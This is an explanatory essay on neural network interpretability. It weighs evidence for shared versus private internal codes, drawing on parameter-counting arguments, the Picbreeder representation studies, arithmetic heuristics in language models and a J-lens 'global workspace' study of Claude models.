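The commenter also distrusted arguments about what selection would favour, and Ruthenis answered that he had tried to consider only which small change would help next. *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* instead counts how many parameter settings are compatible with each possible interface. Its example is a pair of electronic components in series, trained together to act as a signal buffer. A buffer passes on a logical 0 as 0 and a logical 1 as 1, but it accepts a wide range of voltages for each value and outputs a narrower range, so that noise doesn't build up along the circuit.

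In the example, 0 to 1.2 volts at the input stands for 0, and 3.5 to 5 volts stands for 1. The code between the two components can be stranger. Anything below 0.5 or above 4.6 volts might stand for 0, and anything from 2.6 to 3.8 volts for 1. The first component has to turn every acceptable input into a voltage in the right middle band, and the second has to turn every voltage in a middle band into an acceptable output. Write B_i(b) for the band that stands for the value b at interface i, and f_i for what component i does with its parameters θ_i. The requirement is then

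f_i(x, θ_i) ∈ B_{i+1}(b) for b = 0 and b = 1, and for every x in B_i(b)

Given a set of bands, each component can use any parameters that meet its own requirement, whatever the other one does. The number of allowed settings for the pair is therefore the product of the two separate numbers. Taking logarithms, written H, turns the product into a sum:

H(Θ | B₁, B₂, B₃) = H(Θ₁ | B₁, B₂) + H(Θ₂ | B₂, B₃)

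The essay offers an educated guess that training ends up with bands that make this total nearly as large as possible. The guess draws on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed over about 20 years, according to AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). In the models the theory covers, many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, and learning tends to end where such settings are plentiful. A gas fills a room for a similar reason, because far more arrangements of its molecules are spread out than bunched in a corner.

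To see the trade-off in a smaller example, suppose that voltage has only six levels, from 0 to 5, and that each component is a table listing one output level for each input level. At both ends of the system, levels 0 and 1 stand for logical 0, and levels 4 and 5 for logical 1. Between the two components, m levels stand for each value. The first component has m possible outputs for each of its four meaningful inputs and six for each of the other two, giving 36m⁴ possible tables. The second has two possible outputs for each of its 2m meaningful inputs and six for each of the rest, giving 2^(2m) × 6^(6−2m) tables.

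| Middle levels per value (m) | Tables for the first component | Tables for the second component | Tables for the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 5,184 | 186,624 |
| 2 | 576 | 576 | 331,776 |
| 3 | 2,916 | 64 | 186,624 |

A wider middle band gives the first component more freedom, because more of its outputs are acceptable, but it constrains the second, which must handle more inputs correctly. Their total freedom is greatest at an intermediate width.

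For a single pair of components, a private code is as good as a standard one, because the number of settings is the same for every code. There are 90 ways to give each value two middle levels, including odd ones such as levels 0 and 3 for one value and 1 and 5 for the other.

That changes if several components share a line, a case that goes beyond the essay. Suppose that two writers each use one level for 0 and another for 1, and that their readers receive both signals on the same wire without knowing which writer sent them. If the writers use the same code, each reader has two levels to get right, which leaves it 5,184 possible tables. If the codes match for only one of the values, it has three levels to get right and 1,728 tables, and if they match for neither, four levels and 576 tables. Counting every combination that works, identical codes make up the following share:

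| Readers that both writers have in common | Working systems in which the writers use the same code |
| --- | --- |
| None (each writer has its own reader) | 3% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 97% |

The example gives Pope's view a mechanism that doesn't depend on the speed of learning, though real networks aren't lookup tables and the exact percentages mean little. A common code becomes likely when many components read several writers through the same input. Two attention heads that write to separate regions of the residual stream, for different readers, match the case in the first row.

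None of this extends to the components' interiors. The total includes every internal arrangement that produces acceptable outputs, whether tangled or tidy, so an interface has a greater advantage the more freedom it leaves to the interiors. The argument can therefore support Pope's view of channels, but it fits Ruthenis's view of interiors better than Pope's.

### Is there any freedom left to count?

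One commenter on the essay objected that a trained network has very little freedom. Unless the task is very easy for a model of that size, spare capacity can always be used for something, such as predicting text slightly better or memorising a few more training examples. Even if the number of allowed settings is as large as the constraints permit, the constraints tighten until almost nothing is free. Another commenter replied that a network with one hidden layer of 500 units has at least 500! successful settings, because the units can swap places. The first had already set such cases aside. That freedom exists whatever the network has learned, so it carries no information about the learning.

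*Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post that compares evolution with neural network training, gives a better reason to doubt the objection. In a population of effective size N_e, selection can reliably act on a difference in fitness s only if |s|N_e ≥ 1. If N_e is 10,000, selection can't reliably favour an advantage smaller than 0.01%. According to the post, most directions in which a genome or a set of weights could change are nearly neutral. Gradient descent usually estimates its slope from random samples of the data, so it could also miss very small gains. This might leave some capacity free, though how much would have to be measured.

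The commenter who raised the objection proposed counting freedom separately for each data point. If a circuit stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, changing its weights won't affect the output on most inputs, because most inputs don't need that fact. In the lookup-table example, any single input uses two of the 12 entries, one from each table, and leaves the other ten free, even though eight entries matter over the whole training set when m is 2. Weights that matter on the same inputs probably belong to the same skill or fact, so patterns of freedom could help researchers find a network's components. Researchers would need a separate test for the format of the components' messages, because the Eiffel Tower circuit would show the same pattern whether many later circuits could read its output or only one.

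## The view that training leaves codes private and entangled

An ordinary loss function depends only on a network's outputs, so it can't reward a tidy internal code. For some channels, a short calculation shows how much the code can vary without changing those outputs.

### The same behaviour in many codes

Suppose that one component sends another a message m, which is a list of numbers, and that the reader multiplies it by a matrix of weights B. Take any invertible matrix S, meaning one whose effect another matrix, S⁻¹, can undo. Multiply the writer's output by S and put S⁻¹ in front of the reader. The result is then

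(B S⁻¹)(S m) = B m

This holds for every message, so the loss is exactly the same and gives training no reason to prefer one code to the other.

In the walking robot, for example, a sensor component might send the loads on the left and right legs to a reader that adds twice the left load to five times the right. If the loads are 3 and 1, the message is (3, 1) and the result is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. Now take these two matrices, with a semicolon between the rows:

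S = [2 1; 1 1]  S⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

The writer now sends (7, 4), and the reader's weights change from (2, 5) to (−3, 8). The result is −3 × 7 + 8 × 4, which is still 11. The robot walks as before, but neither number in the message stands for a single leg any more.

An attention head turns what it reads into a short list of values, and an output matrix writes the result back to the residual stream. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that multiplying the values by any invertible matrix leaves the head's output unchanged if the output matrix undoes the change. For a list of 64 values, a common size, the invertible matrix has 4,096 numbers to choose.

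The argument holds only for a linear channel. A ReLU, a common type of neuron, replaces negative numbers with zero, so two of them turn (3, −1) into (3, 0). If S scrambles the message first, the neurons receive (5, 2), which they leave unchanged, and unscrambling gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). Neurons can still swap places without changing what the network does, but they can't mix their signals freely, so their code is less arbitrary than the code in a linear channel.

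### One frame on a shared channel

This freedom shrinks when many components use the same channel. Suppose 5 writers each have a separate line to each of 8 readers. Each of the 40 pairs can then have its own S. But if the writers all add their messages to the same few numbers, and every reader reads the total, there is only one S to choose.

Suppose just one writer switches to the scrambled code. A reader with weights (2, 5) then turns that writer's (7, 4) into 34 instead of 11. If the reader changes its weights to (−3, 8) to compensate, it turns the other four writers' (3, 1) into −1 instead of 11. Behaviour stays the same only if all 13 components change together, by the same matrix.

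*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that in grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of values, all the heads in a group must use the same code for those values. Heads with separate values can each have their own code. A layer with 32 heads in eight groups therefore has eight separate codes for its values instead of 32.

The resulting common frame is still arbitrary to an outsider, who would have to work out S before reading anything. Sharing a frame also doesn't mean sharing a vocabulary. In a ten-number channel, each of the five writers could use a separate pair of numbers and encode the left leg's load in its own way. A single matrix would still transform the whole channel, but a reader that needed the load from every writer would have to learn five codes. Some other pressure, such as limited room in the channel combined with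 many common readers, has to make the writers use the same direction for the same thing. The J-space, where several operations use the same state for "France", suggests that language models do share some vocabulary.

### What breaks the tie

Most language models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, which rules out most choices of S. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) explains that the rotations Elhage and colleagues described still work in models that use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. The matrix S above does not work, because it stretches (3, 1) into (7, 4), increasing the length from about 3.2 to about 8.1. A quarter-turn to (−1, 3) would work because it keeps the length the same.

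Designers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually grows with the sum of their squares. If the robot's writer just passes on the two loads, the squares of its weights and the reader's add up to 31. With the scrambled code they add up to 80, so the penalty favours the original. But the total stays at 31 if the original code is rotated by any angle, so this penalty doesn't favour a code with one number per leg. A penalty on the weights' absolute sizes slightly favours such a code, because their sum is 9 for the original and about 9.9 after an eighth of a turn.

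The optimiser, the rule that converts slopes into weight changes, also matters. In plain gradient descent, the reader's weights change in proportion to the message, so for the same error and step size, the reader's update shifts the output 6.5 times as far with (7, 4) as with (3, 1). Rotating the code makes no difference in plain gradient descent, but it does with Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) claims that no standard optimiser is neutral to changes of code in a transformer. Two networks that behave identically at first can therefore develop differently.

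Among codes with equal loss, training favours those that have small weights or allow fast progress. Such a code might happen to be convenient for other components or for people, but neither bias guarantees this.

### Tangled code that works

Anyone who finds S can easily read an orderly code scrambled by S. A bigger problem would be a computation that is itself tangled, as the 1,500-line MySQL function may be. The commenter who pointed out the function's five phases also argued for taking them seriously, because boundaries at random line numbers would be clearly worse.

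Researchers could apply a similar test to a trained network by comparing a proposed division into components with random divisions. But passing the test would show only that the network has parts. The five phases of the database function can still share hundreds of variables, so a programmer who changes one phase may have to check the other four.

Kumar and colleagues also compare bad representations to "spaghetti code", software full of special cases and copied logic. Their hypothesis concerns two faults. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one procedure for counting bricks and another for counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change a person's hair colour in a picture also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored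 representation, which captures each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

The database function is mainly an example of entanglement, because reusing variables creates extra dependencies rather than extra copies. Kumar and colleagues explain fracture differently. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus problems require some arithmetic before the model has a reliable general procedure for it, so training may build separate arithmetic rules just for calculus. Merging the copies later would require a coordinated change, which a greedy process could easily miss.

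### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues tested their hypothesis on networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Each internal neuron can also be displayed as a picture of how active it is at every position.

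The comparison used a skull, a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and combined the networks that generated the chosen pictures, occasionally adding neurons and connections. Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network into a standard layered one that performs the same computation. They then gave the layered network random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The pictures from the trained networks look essentially identical to the originals.

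The evolved and trained networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and only 24 neurons have distinct patterns, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's neurons show irregular patchworks, and nothing is symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, make it wink, or swing the apple's stem. In the trained skull network, every weight they varied only distorted the picture. Networks made entirely of ReLUs were similarly disordered.

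One objection, based on the matrix argument, is that the trained network might have a tidy representation that looks messy neuron by neuron. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing each layer's activity along its principal components, the directions in which it varies most, and found only slightly more order. They also changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight in a randomly rotated code. The evolved network still produced sensible variations, and the trained one still produced distortions. These results make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation for the apparent mess, but they don't exclude a few meaningful directions in the trained network, because random directions would probably miss them.

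*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same gap in causal terms. Two representations can produce the same normal outputs but respond differently when someone intervenes on the system. The loss function depends only on the normal outputs, so it does not distinguish between the two.

### How much the small image networks can show

The task puts little pressure on a network to learn the picture's symmetry. The training data contain every pixel of the 256-by-256 picture, so there are no unseen pixels that a network could get wrong by learning the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but leave that experiment to future work. They also argue that more data can't help much at the frontier of knowledge, where examples are scarce by definition.

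The evolved networks also underwent a different kind of selection. People chose pictures that interested them and whose offspring were also worth choosing, which favoured networks that varied in sensible ways. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human guidance, produced more bloated networks. This suggests that the main cause is the fixed target rather than gradient descent. It also supports the narrower claim that performance on a fixed target isn't enough to produce tidy representations.

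Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, call the evidence limited because the pictures are synthetic products of human selection. Their experiments suggest that a network's layout strongly affects how orderly it is inside. When they kept the evolved network's wiring pattern and trained new weights, the result was partly symmetric inside. They also repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, then retrained the network. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons were visibly more orderly. The benefit peaked at a number of layers that differed from picture to picture. They found similar signs of order for pictures from outside Picbreeder.

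Do and colleagues score a network by the share of its non-zero weights that can change slightly while an image-recognition model still recognises the object. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while theirs always scored above zero. The measure is crude because it counts a weight that hardly affects the picture the same as one that opens the skull's mouth. Still, their results make it hard to argue that gradient descent inevitably produces the disorder.

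*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) reports a practical advantage for tidy networks. Lehman and Stanley both worked on the original paper, so this isn't an independent test. They trained image networks on one region of a picture, gradually changing it (opening the skull's mouth, for example) and then changing it back. After 30 cycles, the evolved networks still drew the rest of the picture well, while conventionally trained ones had damaged it. When the change was an X painted across one side of the skull, every network did badly. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made their losses worse, apparently because training used those neurons for new features that didn't follow the old organisation.

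Most of the target pictures came from varying the evolved networks' own weights, which could have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore also used two sequences made with an image-editing model, and the evolved networks again did better. Some edited targets worked less well than others.

Their simplest experiment shows which fault does the damage. It uses the function y = |x|, which two ReLUs can compute exactly:

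|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Lehman and Stanley built a network this way by hand, trained it only on positive x while the slope went from 1 to 0.25 and back, and tested it on negative x. It kept its accuracy much better than networks trained from scratch, provided the slope changed in small steps. But forgetting in this test is a sign of entanglement more than of fracture. A network with entirely separate weights for positive and negative x would represent the symmetry in two disconnected pieces, yet it would forget nothing, because training on positive x would never change the weights for negative x.

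In every version, the tidy network's advantage appears only when training moves on to something new, so the loss on the original task can't reflect it in advance. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing pressure by adding a loss term that rewards regular representations.

### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Language models provide evidence from networks that were not built to draw a single picture. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all now several generations old, completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, the researchers replaced a component's activity with its activity on a different sum and measured how the answer's probability changed. In the smaller Llama model, the components they identified accounted for 96%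 of its performance on these prompts, and about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for high accuracy.

Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the important neurons to narrow rules. One neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. In an invented example, one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 165, and a third favours any number that ends in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

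Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy, which had averaged 95%, by 29 points on sums to which the rule applied and by less on other sums. The model often still answered correctly because other rules supported the right answer. Its mistakes came from weaker support for the correct answer rather than a lack of rules, since slightly more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right.

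This looks like fracture, because the models had no single procedure for subtraction, and roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to it. Yet many of the rules shared an output format. They could add up to an answer only because each raised the scores of the same numeric tokens. The result is therefore stronger evidence for private, disorderly methods than for private codes, and it fits Ruthenis's picture of idiosyncratic heuristics that share a channel.

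The same pattern appears in tasks other than subtraction. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of Anthropic's Claude, which added 36 and 59 partly through a rule that "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". Another of their examples, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, suggests that a system can compute a well-organised result in a disorganised way. The network represented the state of the board, but worked it out with rules for particular squares, such as one that applies only if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

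The arithmetic evidence has limits. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of rules by eye, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise. The models they studied also read numbers of up to several digits as single tokens. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the column method taught in schools.

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can end up much tidier. Sheppard and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Trained with weight decay, it answered at least 99% of its training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps, but got nearly all new problems wrong for tens of thousands more. At about 79,000 steps it could solve the new problems too. Regular patterns had been forming inside it throughout. Its training accuracy had almost no room to improve after the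 first 1,000 steps, so some other pressure must have favoured those patterns. Weight decay is a likely one, though networks sometimes make the same switch without it. Nikankin and colleagues saw no comparable switch in Pythia. Its narrow rules explained most of its arithmetic at both the first checkpoint they studied, after 23,000 steps, and the last, after 143,000.

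## Evidence for a common format inside large language models

The arithmetic rules in Llama 3 and Pythia share a format at the point where the model scores its possible answers. Every component that affects the output has to use that format eventually, so sharing it reveals little about how a model's parts communicate before then. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the middle of the model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on two other model sizes, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

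### From an internal state to a list of words

The J-lens starts from a small change to the residual stream at one layer and one token. Later layers carry the change forward, so it shifts the stream's final state at that token and at every token after it. For a small enough change, the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix called a Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over token positions and over the thousand prompts, which leaves one matrix per layer:

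J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]  for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is its final state at the same token or a later one, and E stands for the average. To read a state, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then treat the result as if the model had reached its last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

The norm step rescales the vector, W_U is the matrix the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which rank the tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the stream, called that token's J-lens vector.

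The averaging separates what a state stands for from how it is used in any one prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening the state for "France" raises the score of "Paris" by 3 when the prompt is about the capital, of "French" by 3 when it is about the language, and so on. It also raises the score of "France" by 2 every time, because the country's name might come later in the text. The answer's score rises most in any single prompt, but averaged over 30 prompts with different answers, each answer rises by only 0.1 while "France" still rises by 2. In practice, ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to outperform two older methods at finding the hidden steps of a computation.

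One of those methods, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the model's scoring matrix directly to the middle layers. This assumes that a word has the same direction at every depth, which works well near the output. But on a prompt whose hidden steps were "color", "Mars" and "red", the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" at depths where the J-lens already gave recognisable words.

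The comparison also shows that the format changes considerably between layers. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100, roughly by percentage of the model's depth. Between about layers 38 and 58, the average similarity between a word's J-lens vector and its output direction rises from near zero to about 0.7, where 1 means that they point the same way. For a typical word, the J-lens vector must therefore turn by at least about 44 degrees over those layers. Components at layers 38 and 58 can both read "France", but they need different weights to do so.

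### A band of layers and about 25 directions

The J-lens output is noisy until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, the word lists sharply favour a few words, and the same word tends to stay near the top from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the lists become predictions of the next token.

These measurements all depend on the J-lens, so the empty early layers could reflect a weakness of the method. Gurnee and colleagues tested the boundary without it by replacing a country's name in an ordinary sentence with blends of two countries' input vectors in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's internal state changed fairly smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched between them at a threshold. Something does change in the model at that depth, but the early layers might still contain shared content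 in a form the J-lens can't read.

The researchers counted the directions in use by rebuilding each state from J-lens vectors, adding vectors until another one helped no more than a random direction would. The median count in the middle layers was about 25. Together, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the states, after subtracting what random directions would explain.

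Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the single word "shark", the J-lens list already included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present anywhere in the middle layers at a given moment, and one or two at any single layer. With 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category was present after the first few, including words the model hadn't reached yet. The count stayed high because the model represented the category by many of its members.

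The 10% figure seems to fit Ruthenis's expectation of a shared channel alongside a lot of private processing better than Pope's view that circuits can generally interpret one another. But information outside the J-space isn't necessarily private. The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that are a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues also tried averaging the model's states just before it would output a given word, which works for longer words too. When prompted for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model output "Russian". When the researchers replaced the Tchaikovsky vector with the Beethoven one, it output "German". The fragments of the two names couldn't produce this change. So some content the model can use flexibly lies outside the J-space, and the rest of the variance could include formats that many components share but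 that match no word.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. The researchers built a vector for each concept from the model's state after prompts such as "Tell me about soccer". Only 6–7% of each vector's variance was in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Swapping the J-space part of the item's vector for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. This is partly to be expected, because the J-lens is defined to pick out states that affect what the model says.

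### Amplification and relay

If a model has a shared format, many of its components should read it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such components in the model's weights, starting with the feed-forward layers. They fed single directions into the next feed-forward layer and divided the size of its response by the size of its response to random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio was about 1 before the middle layers and rose to roughly 10 within them. For the directions that individual neurons write to, it stayed near 1 throughout. The researchers treat the test as an approximation because it presents each direction without the rest of a normal state.

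Another test compared each neuron's input weights with two equally large sets of vectors, J-lens vectors and directions from neurons in neighbouring layers. In the middle layers, the closest match was a J-lens vector for 60–65% of neurons, compared with about 15% in earlier layers and 50% expected by chance. So the strong response doesn't come from only a few neurons.

An attention head that relays "France" between tokens should produce an output closer to "France" than to "Spain". The researchers scored every head in the middle layers on how well it preserves such distinctions and how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors, then took the best 1%. They repeated the search for several other sets of directions, including a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which keeps their lengths and the angles between them but points them elsewhere. No heads relayed the sets unrelated to the J-space nearly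 as well.

Removing the relay heads changed the contents of the J-space more than it changed the output. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens words remained, compared with 86% after removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's likeliest next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a concept into the user's message by adding its J-lens vector, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model named the concept 54% of the time with the relay heads and 9% without them, while removing random heads didn't lower the rate.

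### How much follows from the definition?

J-lens vectors are, by construction, directions that affect the model's outputs. That makes some of these results less surprising, the tenfold amplification above all.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, and the next layer multiplies the first by 10 and adds the result back to it. A state (a, b) then becomes (11a, b). If the model scores some word by adding the two final numbers, the score is 11a + b, so the word's J-lens vector is (11, 1). The score weights the final numbers equally, but the J-lens vector points almost entirely along the first, which the layer amplifies. The method would therefore find strongly amplified directions even if only that layer read them.

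The rotated copy rules out the possibility that heads would relay any set of vectors with the same internal geometry. But it can't separate a shared vocabulary of words from any other set of influential directions, because the rotation also breaks the link with the output. Random directions and neuron outputs can't do this either, because nobody chose them for their effect on the output. A more direct control would start with random output directions in place of words and trace them back through the same J_ℓ. The study's comparison sets don't include this control.

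A better control uses sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that break a model's states into a large dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues ranked these features by how sharply each favours a few words over the rest of the vocabulary. The ranking doesn't depend on the size of a feature's effect, so a feature that strongly shifted thousands of words by similar amounts would rank low. Feed-forward layers amplified the top-ranked features most and the bottom half hardly at all. In the early part of the band, they amplified the top-ranked features even more than the J-lens vectors. The ranking still depends on the lens, but this result makes it less likely that influence on the output alone explains the amplification.

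The relay heads raise a similar problem. A state can affect later tokens only through attention, and the J-lens averages over later tokens, so its vectors should favour whatever the heads carry. The researchers also built versions of the lens that counted only the effect on the current token or held the attention patterns fixed. These versions found hidden steps about as well as the original, and ablating their vectors disrupted the output to a similar extent, but the reported comparisons don't include the relay tests. Removing the heads had a modest effect on ordinary predictions, which is more reassuring because it suggests that the search didn't simply pick the heads that matter most for the next token.

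On balance, the weights are moderate evidence that the middle layers use a format that many components read. This counts against the view that training leaves all codes private, but it doesn't favour Pope's view over Ruthenis's, since both expect shared channels.

### One state, many operations

The swap experiments depend less on the definition. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector the state contains and exchange the amounts. With the two vectors side by side in a matrix V, the calculation is

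c = V⁺h  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which recovers the two amounts c from the state h, and σ exchanges them. If a state contains 5 units of "France" and 1 of "China", it ends up with 1 and 5, and the rest of the state stays the same.

The J-lens selects the "China" vector because, on average, it makes the model more likely to say "China". This definition doesn't imply that replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector should make the model answer "Beijing". Yet the same swap made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question.

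How far this generalises depends on the subject. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. It tended to fail where the J-lens vector was only weakly present beforehand. The model may lack a common code for small numbers, or it may have one that doesn't line up with the number tokens.

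Swaps also work on steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps changed the answer as intended 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" vector could already contain a bit of "6", so the clearest evidence comes from a sum. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model's most likely answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). No answer hidden in the vector for 63 could produce both results, so the later steps must have operated on it. Replacing "doubled", which was also in the J-space, with "tripled" gave 70 as well.

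In the first addition in that sum, by contrast, swapping the vectors for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model apparently added the two numbers outside the J-space and wrote only the result there. Most of the influence on the answer also flowed through parts of the state that the J-lens doesn't name. This combination matches Ruthenis's picture well and fits the narrow arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in other models.

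In a further control, the researchers identified the hidden concept without the J-lens. For a question with "China" as an unstated intermediate step, they averaged the model's states over various prompts that imply China and subtracted the average for all the hidden concepts. The part of the resulting vector in the J-space held 10–15% of its variance. Across 90 questions, swapping this part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space contents at their original values, the remainder's success rate dropped to 6%, so most of its effect had evidently come from later layers rewriting the concept into the J-space. The control still relies on the J-lens to divide the vector, but it measures the effect on a further inference rather than on whether the model outputs the concept's word.

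### Tasks that bypass the J-space

If everything in a model used the common format, overwriting it should affect every task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages and, while it read the question, replaced the J-lens vector for the passage's language with that of another language. The answers below are for a Spanish passage, with the Spanish vector replaced by the French one.

| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
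| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language followed the swap almost every time, while its output on the last two tasks hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists about equally often in all the tasks, so this doesn't prove that the model is using the word. The model must also hold the passage's language in at least one other form, which guides its writing. This resembles a mild case of what Kumar and colleagues call fracture, with separate mechanisms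 for one fact, though here the duplication looks more like a division of labour than a fault.

Line length gives an even cleaner example. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to track how many characters it has written so that it breaks each line in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the J-lens lists contained essentially no numbers, and a swap that changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lists, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of the number, numbers appeared in even more places, and the swap changed its answer from F to S. The pattern held across 11 passages.

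Much like the camper's alarm, the count guides one activity but isn't available for others until something requires it. Unlike the camper, who has to work out what the alarm means, the model produced a usable number within a single reading of the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what brings information into the J-space, so the model might have translated the count it uses for line breaks or counted again by another route. Either way, the result supports Ruthenis's view over Pope's, because the swap would probably have moved the line breaks if the line-breaking circuit used a code that other components could read.

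The separation also holds in the other direction, since the model can evidently write to the shared J-space with little effect on the rest of its representation of the text. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, "python" appeared in its J-space, but a detector for real Python code, built from the model's states with the J-space part removed, barely responded. Detectors for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation also barely responded to imagined changes, whereas real examples moved the detectors by three to six standard deviations.

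The broadest test removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over narrower or wider ranges of layers, and scored Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Scores on five tasks hardly changed even in the most severe version: multiple-choice knowledge questions, picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment and judging grammar. Scores on seven fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, trivia, questions that combine two facts, translation and writing sonnets. The other two tasks used school maths problems, and the model did much better when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

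Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between routine and flexible processing. But the five unaffected tasks mostly let the model choose from given options or copy from a text, while the seven affected ones mostly require it to come up with words. Performance on knowledge questions fell only when the prompt offered no options. Since J-lens vectors affect which words a model outputs, removing them might simply make words harder to produce. The researchers guarded against this by leaving in place the vectors of the ten most likely next tokens. The maths problems are better evidence against this possibility, because performance held up better when the model wrote out its working, which takes far more words than a bare answer. The researchers explain this result by suggesting that the written steps replace intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to carry.

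### Comparison with the brain's global workspace

The study takes its name from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a neural version in which neurons with long-range connections share the information. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the functional part of the theory and take no position on whether a language model experiences anything.

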